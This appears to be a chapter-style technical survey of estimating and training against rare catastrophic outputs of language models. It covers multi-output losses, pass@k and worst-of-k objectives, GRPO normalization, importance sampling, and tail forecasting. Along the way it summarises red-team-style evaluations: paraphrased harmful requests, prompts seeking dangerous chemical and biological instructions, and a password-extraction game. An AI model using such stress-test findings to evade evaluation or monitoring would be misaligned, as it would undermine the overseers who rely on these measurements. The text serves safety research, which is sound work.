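In *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017) study losses of the form $L(r,y_1,\dots,y_m)$, where the $m$ outputs are independent draws from the same distribution. The definition of elicitability is otherwise unchanged.

Two outputs are enough for the variance, because

$$E\big[\tfrac12(Y_1-Y_2)^2\big]=E[Y^2]-\mu^2=\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

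Squared loss elicits means, and the mean of $\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2$ over two independent draws is the variance, so the loss $\big(r-\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2\big)^2$ elicits the variance. For Model A, $\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2$ is 0 or 0.5 for nearly every pair of outputs and about 500,000 for a pair with one catastrophe, and its average is 998.98.

The variance fails the mixture test for one-output losses, but that test doesn't apply to pairs. For example, if one model always scores 0 and another always scores 1, two outputs from the same model always match. If a service picks one of the models at random for each query, two outputs differ half the time, so the service's pairs are not a mixture of the two models' pairs. This argument requires the outputs to be independent. If the service instead sent both queries to the same model, the outputs would always match and the monitor would learn a variance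 of 0.

With $m$ independent outputs, the expected loss of a report $r$ is

$$\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_m}p(y_1)\cdots p(y_m)\,L(r,y_1,\dots,y_m),$$

which is a polynomial of degree at most $m$ in the output probabilities. For $m=1$ it is linear. When there are finitely many possible outputs, every feature that is itself a polynomial of degree $m$ is elicitable with $m$ outputs. We write it as the mean of some function of the outputs and apply squared loss to that function.

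The sum of squared probabilities, $\sum_y p(y)^2$, is another example. It equals the probability that two independent outputs are identical, so the loss $(r-\mathbf 1\{y_1=y_2\})^2$ elicits it. Its inverse measures diversity and equals $N$ for a model with $N$ equally likely answers. If the loss uses only one output at a time, a monitor needs $N-1$ numbers to compute this feature, as many as for the whole distribution. Comparing two outputs reduces this to a single number, which Frongillo and Kash call remarkable. Long texts almost never match exactly, so in practice a developer would compare something coarser, such as final answers.

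Two outputs also suffice for some ratios. Frongillo and Waggoner give the example of the Gini coefficient, $E|Y_1-Y_2|/(2E[Y])$, which economists use to measure inequality. For harm scores, it measures how concentrated the harm is in a few outputs. It is 0.999 for Model A and 0 for Model B.

Learning a feature directly can also be easier than computing it from other features. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues simulated data whose mean followed a sine wave while the variance stayed constant. They fitted one linear model of the variance with the two-output loss and compared it with separate linear models for the means of $Y$ and $Y^2$. With enough data, the two-output method was far more accurate, because the variance was a linear function of the input and the two means weren't. They had only one outcome per input, so they paired outcomes from neighboring inputs, but a developer can run a language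 model twice on the same prompt.

### The worst of k outputs

The expected worst score among $k$ outputs is elicitable with $k$ outputs, using the loss $(r-\max(y_1,\dots,y_k))^2$. For Model B it is always 1.019. For Model A it rises with $k$:

| $k$ | Chance that $k$ outputs include a catastrophe | Expected worst of $k$ | Expected shortfall of the worst $1/k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.019 | 1.019 |
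| 10 | 1.0% | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 96.0 | 100.9 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 632.7 | 1000 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 999.95 | 1000 |

The last two columns are close because both features are averages of high quantiles. If $q_u$ is the quantile at level $u$, then

$$E[\max(Y_1,\dots,Y_k)]=\int_0^1 k\,u^{k-1}\,q_u\,du.$$

For $k=100$, the weight $k\,u^{k-1}$ is 100 at the top, 37 at the 99% level and 0.6 at the 95% level. Expected shortfall of the worst 1% gives a weight of 100 to every level above 99% and none to the rest. The expected worst score among $k$ outputs therefore can't exceed the expected shortfall of the worst $1/k$. If scores are never negative, it is also at least 63% of that shortfall, because at least 63% of the weight falls on the top $1/k$ of levels and the weight increases toward the top.

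A developer who wants a single-number target for tail severity can use the worst of $k$ outputs, which approximates expected shortfall to within a factor of 1.6. But this requires $k$ outputs per training example, while the joint loss for the quantile and the shortfall requires only one.

### Why no fixed number of outputs is enough for the worst case

Suppose some loss on $m$ outputs elicited the worst-case harm and had finite expected losses. Take a model whose worst-case harm is 1, and replace a share $\varepsilon$ of its outputs with outputs of harm 1000. Let $D(\varepsilon)$ be the expected loss of reporting 1 minus that of reporting 1000.

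1. At $\varepsilon=0$ the correct report is 1, so $D(0)$ is negative.
2. $D$ is a polynomial in $\varepsilon$, so it is continuous and stays negative for small positive $\varepsilon$.
3. For every positive $\varepsilon$ the worst case is 1000, so $D(\varepsilon)$ should be positive. This is a contradiction.

The same proof rules out any feature that jumps as we change the proportions of a mixture, including the lower median and the answer to "Can the model ever do X?" Using more outputs helps at any particular replacement rate $\varepsilon$, since the chance that $m$ outputs include a replacement is roughly $m\varepsilon$ when $m\varepsilon$ is small. But for any fixed $m$, $\varepsilon$ can be far smaller than $1/m$, and then the outputs will rarely include a replacement.

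Some features cannot be elicited by themselves even though they have no jumps. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues give the example $p_1-\tfrac12\sin(1/p_2)$, for three possible outputs. The distributions where this feature equals 0 form a curve that crosses a straight line infinitely many times without containing it. No polynomial equation can describe such a curve, so no loss computed on a fixed number of outputs can elicit the feature by itself. A monitor can still easily compute it from reports of $p_1$ and $p_2$.

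### Rewarding the best of k answers

Language model developers use losses on several outputs mainly to improve performance, not safety. When a program can check answers, as in mathematics and coding, a user can sample $k$ answers and keep one that passes. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. For graded rewards, the equivalent is max@k, the expected reward of the best of $k$ answers.

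Average reward and max@k can rank policies differently. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two policies whose average rewards are 6 and 5. Their max@2, the average reward of the better of two answers, is 6 for the first policy and 7.5 for the second. This would happen if the first always earned 6 and the second earned 0 or 10 with equal probability.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to train on pass@k using $n$ sampled answers to a prompt, where $n$ is at least $k$:

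1. Consider every possible group of $k$ answers among the $n$. A group succeeds if it contains a correct answer.
2. Give each answer a credit equal to the number of successful groups it belongs to, divided by the total number of groups.
3. Raise the log probability of each answer in proportion to its credit.

Suppose $n=4$, $k=2$ and one answer is correct. The four answers form six pairs. The correct answer belongs to three of them, which all succeed, so its credit is 3/6. Each wrong answer belongs to one successful pair, so its credit is 1/6.

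The resulting update is unbiased, meaning that on average it follows the gradient of pass@k exactly. An unbiased estimate of pass@k requires at least $k$ answers, because pass@k is a polynomial of degree $k$ in the success rate, and $n$ answers can give unbiased estimates only of polynomials of degree up to $n$.

Wrong answers get credit for appearing alongside correct ones, which Zhang and colleagues call "hitchhiking". This adds noise to the update but doesn't bias it. To reduce the noise, Walder and Karkhanis subtract what each group would have scored without the answer in question. The wrong answers' credit then falls to 0, and the correct answer keeps its 3/6. If two of the four answers are correct, each gets 2/6, because each is redundant in the pair that contains both. The update stays unbiased because the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer receiving the credit.

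If a model's success rate on a problem is $w$, pass@k is $1-(1-w)^k$, and its slope in $w$ is $k(1-w)^{k-1}$. For $k=10$, the slope is 9.1 at a success rate of 1% but only 0.02 at 50%. Training on pass@k therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

### Results on mathematics and code

Walder and Karkhanis trained several small models released in 2024. The table shows the results for Gemma2-9B in percent, averaged over three runs. HumanEval is a set of programming problems. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, and they used an easy subset of it.

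| Test | Trained on | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | pass@1 | 22.2 | 42.6 |
| | pass@8 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval | pass@1 | 37.7 | 61.0 |
| | pass@8 | 35.8 | 71.9 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | pass@1 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| | pass@8 | 26.7 | 44.5 |

On MATH and HumanEval, training on pass@8 slightly lowered the success rate of single answers and substantially raised the chance of at least one success in 16. On the puzzles, training on pass@8 improved both, because ordinary training stalled. In another experiment, training on pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to pass@1 kept gains in pass@k without lowering pass@1.

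The gains depend on details of the estimator. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. On the MBPP problems, max@128 was 0.619 before training, 0.484 after training with Walder and Karkhanis's estimator, and 0.710 after training with Bagirov and colleagues' version, which corrects for reusing answers from a slightly older policy.

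One weakness of the original estimator is that it never gives an answer negative credit. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a further amount from the credits so that they add up to zero in each batch, without biasing the update. By the end of training, an approximate measure of the noise in the updates was 77% lower, and average pass@256 on five mathematics tests was 5.2% higher for one model and 2.4% higher for another.

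### What group normalization optimizes

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This can reduce noise, but it also changes the objective.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and a prompt's success rate is $p$. In a large group, the mean is close to $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the average update is

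$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\,2\arcsin\sqrt p.$$

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that GRPO in this limit maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. For groups of any size, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the objective is an increasing function of the success rate $p$. Normalization therefore changes how much each prompt counts, but not which answers are better for a given prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this reweighting as the "difficulty bias" that led other researchers to propose Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

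The effect is limited in small groups. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that in groups of $G$ answers, the slope of the objective in $p$ is always between $2(G-1)/G$ and $\sqrt{G-1}$. For $G=2$ both bounds are 1, so GRPO maximizes the plain success rate. For $G=16$ the bounds are 1.9 and 3.9.

In a safety example, the reward is 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. The table shows how much each objective improves per unit reduction in a prompt's harm rate.

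| Prompt's harm rate | Mean harm | Worst of 16 | GRPO, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 15.8 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 1 | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0005 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.00000000000002 | 2.8 |

GRPO gives more weight to prompts where the model is rarely harmful than to prompts where it is harmful half the time, but at most about twice as much.

Normalization has a more serious effect when harm scores are graded. If one answer in a group of $G$ has harm $M$ and the rest have harm 0, its score is $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from the group mean, whatever $M$ is. In Model A, a catastrophe of harm 1000 and a lapse of harm 1 therefore produce updates of the same size. Lapses are 19 times as common, so they provide most of the training signal, although catastrophes account for 98% of the mean harm. Increasing the penalty for catastrophes has no effect in such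 groups.

GRPO can also cancel a reward that depends on several outputs. Suppose a developer wants more varied answers and rewards both answers in a pair for being different. Both get the same reward, so subtracting the group's mean leaves zero. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that with groups of two, GRPO cancels every reward term that the two answers share. In larger groups, the reward for variety has some effect, but dividing by the standard deviation shifts where training settles, changing the probability of the best answer by as much as 0.19.

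A related problem arises in training on pass@k. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a group has exactly $k$ answers, subtracting the mean from the noise-reduced credits changes the objective from the best of $k$ answers to the best of $k-1$.

### Training on the worst of k for safety

The same method can train a model to make the worst of $k$ answers less harmful. Each answer's credit becomes the average amount by which it raises the worst harm score in its group, and training lowers each answer's probability in proportion to its credit. This objective corresponds to an attacker who can repeat a request $k$ times and keep the most harmful answer.

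Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. All the studies above reward the best answers, on mathematics, code or puzzles. *InfAlign* (2024) presents a more general framework for training a model for a particular inference-time procedure, which could in principle include an attacker's repeated sampling. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained on the worst 10% of answers, an objective close to the worst of 10, and found that the tail improved.

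Results for the best of $k$ answers don't automatically apply to single answers, because the best of $k$ ignores a bad answer whenever another is better. Suppose an answer earns 1 with probability 0.999 and −1000 otherwise. The average reward for a single answer is −0.001, but the average for the best of two independent answers is about 0.999. A developer who trains on the best of $k$ and then deploys the model to give single answers may be weakening the penalty for rare disasters.

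The table shows a different weakness in the worst of $k$. If half the answers to a prompt are harmful, 16 answers almost certainly include a harmful one, and a modest improvement barely changes that. Training on the worst of 16 therefore makes almost no progress on the prompts where the model behaves worst. A developer could start with the mean and increase $k$ as the harm rate falls, the reverse of the schedule Walder and Karkhanis used.

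When harm is binary and already rare, training on the worst of $k$ answers differs little from training on the mean. If the harm rate $h$ is far below $1/k$, the chance of at least one harmful answer is approximately $kh$, so the worst-of-$k$ objective is approximately $k$ times the mean. The two objectives differ much more when harm is graded, because a minor lapse doesn't affect the worst-of-$k$ loss if the group also contains a catastrophe.

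### How many outputs a rare event needs

A group of $k$ answers has a 63% chance of including an event of probability $p$ when $k$ is about $1/p$. If a catastrophe occurs in one of every million answers to a prompt, a worst-of-$k$ objective needs about a million answers to that prompt for every update to be likely to include one. Bagirov and colleagues, who used only eight answers per prompt, name the computation needed for sampling as the main limitation of their method.

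A precise estimate takes many more than $k$ answers, because $k$ answers give only one group. Suppose we use 10,000 outputs of Model A to estimate the 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 outputs is a catastrophe. By a formula in Walder and Karkhanis, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. Computing that chance from the catastrophe rate in the same 10,000 outputs would give about the same standard error, because grouping the outputs adds no information about how often catastrophes occur.

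## Catastrophic outputs too rare to appear in training samples

A harm rate of one in a billion is elicitable, but it is hard to learn from samples. A sample of realistic size will probably contain no catastrophes, and that result is almost equally likely whether the true rate is one in a billion or zero. Changing the loss doesn't solve this problem, so the developer needs other information, such as samples from a different distribution or the model's near misses.

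### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a model gives catastrophic outputs at rate $p$, and a developer draws $n$ independent outputs and finds no catastrophes. This happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 10,000 sampled outputs contain no catastrophe, the developer can rule out rates above about 0.03%. But at a true rate of one in a million, 99% of samples that size would also be clean, so a clean sample is very weak evidence that the rate is zero rather than one in a million. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that such a sample can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

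Estimating the rate of catastrophic outputs takes far more data than bounding it. If a fraction $p$ of outputs are catastrophic and we sample $n$ of them, the standard error of the estimate is about $p/\sqrt{np}$, so a standard error of 10% of $p$ requires about 100 catastrophes. If one output in a million is catastrophic, we would need about 100 million outputs.

A monitor trained on a clean sample will be confidently wrong, because the report that minimizes log loss on the sample is exactly zero.

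### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which catastrophes are common, and then corrects for the change. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ under the model we want to study, $q(y)$ its probability under the proposal, and $H$ the set of harmful outputs. The harm rate $h$ is

$$h=\sum_{y\in H}p(y)=\sum_{y\in H}q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=E_q\big[w(Y)\,\mathbf 1\{Y\in H\}\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

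So we can draw $n$ outputs from the proposal, add up the weights $w$ of the harmful ones and divide by $n$. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the model can. The weights are easy to compute for language models, because we can run both models on the same text and divide the model's probability by the proposal's.

Suppose that catastrophes have probability one in a million under the model and one half under the proposal, and that the proposal preserves their probabilities relative to one another. Each catastrophe then has weight $2\times10^{-6}$. A sample of 100 outputs from the proposal contains about 50 catastrophes and estimates their rate under the model with a standard error of 10% of that rate. Sampling from the model itself would take 100 million outputs to reach the same precision.

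The difficulty is the variance of the estimate,

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(E_p\big[w(Y)\,\mathbf 1\{Y\in H\}\big]-h^2\Big),$$

which is large if the model gives some harmful outputs much more probability than the proposal does. Suppose there are two kinds of catastrophe, each with probability $5\times10^{-7}$ under the model. The proposal produces one kind half the time and the other kind once in a million outputs. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain only the common kind, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, and it will look precise. About once in a thousand samples, the other kind appears with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate jumps to 500 times the true rate. The average over all samples is right, but hardly any single estimate is.

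The ideal proposal would produce only harmful outputs, in proportion to their probability under the model. Every weight would then equal $h$, so a single output would give $h$ exactly. But computing those weights requires already knowing $h$.

Long outputs make the problem worse because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that modest differences at each token can accumulate into wildly varying weights. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the logarithm of the total weight is roughly normal, this variation multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7 for outputs of 100 tokens and by about 22,000 for outputs of 1,000 tokens.

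### Estimating the harm rates of real models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same five models they had used to compare greedy decoding with 10,000 samples. In that comparison, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 1.6% under greedy decoding to 74.0% with 10,000 samples for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but it gave harmful answers to more requests beyond about 1,000 samples per request.

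Drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests takes more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues instead sampled from less safe versions of the models and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a harm rate of around one in 10,000, although a direct sample of 500 would contain a harmful answer only 5% of the time.

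This comparison is convincing only for rates that direct sampling can measure. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with true rates from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and Angell and colleagues left out the requests for which direct sampling found no harm. Some of their estimates are far smaller, down to $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4. Direct sampling could not confirm an estimate that small, and the estimate would be much too low if the proposal missed the most likely kind of harmful answer.

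Angell and colleagues also found that the harm rate for one wording of a request is a poor predictor of the rate for other wordings. They had another model paraphrase the requests, without trying to get past refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm rate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. The distribution of rates over many wordings was more predictable. They could predict the highest rate among 70% of the paraphrases fairly well from the estimates for the other 30%.

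Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They chose more than 300 events with independently established probabilities, some as low as $10^{-9}$, in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For events that depend on particular tokens appearing and have probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation needed to build the proposal distribution. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 per estimate, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

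A proposal that often produces catastrophes is itself dangerous if the model is capable and the outputs have real effects, as an agent's actions do. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid building one. They generate many answers in parallel from the original model and pause at intervals to move effort toward the answers that seem to be heading for harm:

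1. Start 100 answers, each with weight 0.01.
2. Pause after some tokens and group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in harm, judging by the model's internal activations. Suppose 98 look safe and 2 look risky.
3. Continue with 50 answers from each group, dropping some of the safe ones and copying the risky ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so each safe answer now has weight 0.0196 and each risky one 0.0004.
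4. Repeat until the answers are complete, and add up the weights of the harmful ones.

If 5 of the 50 risky answers and none of the safe ones are harmful, the estimate is 0.2%. The estimate is unbiased however we group the answers, though a bad grouping makes it noisier. The method saves little if nothing in a partial answer indicates that harm is coming.

### Testing estimators against known probabilities

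Wu and Hilton studied outputs that are rare because few inputs produce them, rather than because the model rarely samples them. They used deterministic decoding and estimated how often a random input would make a small language model choose a particular next token. They selected tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so direct sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

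Two of the four methods used importance sampling over inputs. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. The better of these two, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine any input's first part with any input's second part, which turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones.

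Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

This loss is the member of Savage's family of losses for the mean with $\phi(y)=-\ln y$. It depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the truth, so the same proportional error counts equally whether the probability is tiny or large. On this loss, both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than the simpler extrapolation method. The simpler method barely improved on guessing the same number for every token.

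However, the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real application. They reran the benchmark without the adjustment, using losses that stay finite at zero and can be adjusted to set how much more they penalize underestimates. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced those tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

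Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that splits a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones, just as one in a billion is one tenth multiplied together nine times. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat QLD on two of the three models and tied on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, QLD won because its errors were mostly overestimates. All the losses in their family elicit the true probability, but a developer still has to decide whether overestimates or underestimates are worse before choosing an estimator.

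Extrapolation from activations doesn't have to find an example of the rare event, which makes it interesting even where it is less accurate. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is computationally infeasible, but we can easily estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random. A developer could also train a model to lower such an estimate. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to adversarial training, the search for bad inputs covered in the next section, but doing it with extrapolation would be a different method.

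Some researchers hope to do without samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights, and suggests that such methods could reduce the compute needed to train on losses dominated by rare events. So far the method works for wide networks with random weights, which are much easier to analyze than trained language models.

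### Training on outputs the model rarely gives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when that output appears in a batch. As the model improves, bad outputs appear less often and progress slows. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* presents a method called RePULSe that keeps up the supply of bad outputs. It trains a second model to produce them, and each update combines two steps:

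- It samples from the main model and applies ordinary reinforcement learning to raise the average reward.
- It samples from the second model, reweights the outputs, and lowers their probability under the main model.

The reweighting approximates a distribution in which the main model's probability for each output is multiplied by a factor that grows with its harm. If $\ell(y)$ is the harm score and $\lambda$ controls the emphasis on the worst outputs, that distribution is

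$$\sigma(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\lambda\ell(y)}}{E_\pi[e^{\lambda\ell(Y)}]}.$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the loss reversed. It also shows which feature the second step lowers. Differentiating the logarithm of the denominator gives

$$\nabla_\theta\ln E_\pi\big[e^{\lambda\ell(Y)}\big]=E_\sigma\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi(Y)\big],$$

and the right side is the direction that the second step moves against. Apart from a factor of $\lambda$, the quantity inside the gradient on the left is the exponential feature that dynamic programming can optimize. If $\sigma$ instead kept only the outputs above a harm threshold, the second step would lower the logarithm of the harm rate.

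In the earlier example, where a single parameter controlled the catastrophe rate $\varepsilon$, the slope of the loss was proportional to $\varepsilon$, so training slowed as catastrophes became rare. The slope of $\ln\varepsilon$ in the same parameter is $1-\varepsilon$, which stays close to 1 as catastrophes become rare. When training on $\ln\varepsilon$, each halving of the rate therefore takes about as long as the last, provided that the second model keeps finding the catastrophes.

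A small experiment shows this effect. It trained DistilGPT2 to continue one prompt with at most two tokens, so that the exact probability of an offensive word could be calculated. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and REINFORCE, lowered that probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a far lower probability, with almost the same average reward.

They then trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. SmolLM, with 135 million parameters, wrote up to 20 tokens per answer, and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters wrote up to 100. They compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE, versions of REINFORCE that penalize low rewards more heavily, and a version of RePULSe without the second model. All methods could draw the same number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model. It still achieved a better tradeoff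 between average reward and the rate of very bad answers, most clearly where that rate was low. It also appeared to make the models harder to attack with adversarial prompts, though the test used only ten.

These experiments don't measure rates as low as one in a million. The tests of the larger model used 10,000 answers per training run, so even a run with no bad answers would leave rates up to 0.03% possible. RePULSe's advantage also depended on training for long enough. With a weaker KL penalty, which makes training converge more slowly, the standard methods did much better than RePULSe because they made twice as many updates. Scaling up could also be difficult, because a model that starts out safer gives the second model fewer bad outputs to learn from. At a larger scale, the second model, which is deliberately trained to be harmful, would also be dangerous if someone stole or leaked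 it.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A single harmless answer to a prompt reveals little, but the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt is informative even when it is small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be:

1. For each evaluation prompt, find the probability $p$ that the model shows the behavior, and convert it to a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
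2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above it.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$ to forecast the highest score among $n$ deployment prompts.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 evaluation prompts has a harm probability of one in 10,000, and the line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast harm probability for the worst prompt is then 0.4% among 10,000 prompts, 3.4% among 100,000 and 13% among a million.

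Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. But the line is still an assumption about untested prompts, and an average score can't confirm it because features such as the tail index aren't elicitable.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation prompts to forecast how bad the worst of up to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The average error of the forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of them missed badly.

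Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, because a single run of the model can compute it. This misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checked for a telltale word. Their predictions of when the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. Importance sampling could reduce the computation such tests need, and Angell and colleagues designed their estimates partly for this purpose.

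### When the forecast fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, by Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum, examines two assumptions behind this forecast: that the tail follows the line out to the scale of the deployment, and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of input that cause the worst scores in deployment. For example, suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation with a million prompts has only a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but a deployment with ten billion will include about a hundred. If the evaluation includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the line fitted to them describes only those prompts.

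Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error in the forecast into parts with different causes:

| Source of error | Usual effect on the forecast | Can training the model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in the highest scores | Too high, when the line uses ten scores | Only its scale |
| A tail that is lighter than the line | Too high | Yes |
| A tail that is heavier than the line | Too low | Yes |
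| A rare, risky kind of input missing from the evaluation | Too low | Yes |

An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, notes that forecasting too high is the safer error. In practice, the errors that make forecasts too low can outweigh those that make them too high. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

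### Training the model to fit the forecast

If a model's scores on common inputs carry no information about its scores on rare ones, a better forecaster won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore keep the forecaster and train the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small part that plays the role of the evaluation and a large part that plays the role of the deployment. They fit the line to the small part and minimize the "forecastability loss",

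$$\sum_j w_j\big(\hat Q_\theta(j)-Y_\theta^{(j)}\big)^2,$$

where $Y_\theta^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score in the large part, $\hat Q_\theta(j)$ is the line's forecast of it, and the weights $w_j$ set how much each rank counts. The sum covers only the ranks that require extrapolation.

Both the forecast and the outcome depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, so a low loss doesn't mean the model is safe. A model with nearly the same risk on every input is easy to forecast, whether that risk is low or high. In one test without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum discard any part of an update that would improve the forecast by raising an input's risk score.

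They tested the method in two artificial settings. In a password game, users try to extract a secret password from a 600-million-parameter language model instructed never to reveal it. In a gridworld, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. Both settings contain a rare, risky kind of input that the evaluation set usually lacks. In the password game, for instance, optimized attacks make up 0.32% of prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually has none, while a deployment set of 891 usually has at least one.

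The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on new sets of inputs. "Correction" means adjusting the forecasts afterwards with a formula fitted to the training sets.

| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | Below 6 | 6 |
| Training to reduce risk directly | Below 6 | 15 |
| Training to reduce risk, with correction | Below 6 | 26 |
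| Forecastability training | About 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training, with correction | About 75 | 52 |

The factors of 60 and 14 are for squared error, so the typical error fell by factors of about 8 and 4. In the gridworld, forecastability training alone did no better than ordinary training for higher reward, and did better only after correction.

It didn't make the models less safe. In the password game, it lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, as much as direct training against leaks did. In the gridworld, it reduced the worst shortfall from the best achievable reward by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training.

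The risk score in the password game covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could lower its score without becoming safer. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter version of the model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. By the $3/n$ rule, this bounds the trained model's leak rate on such prompts at about 0.04%, which is reassuring but far from confirming a reduction of 40 orders of magnitude.

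Results on the real toxic prompts were more modest. In the first attempts, both forecastability training and direct training against risk ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which means the typical error fell by a factor of about 1.8. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

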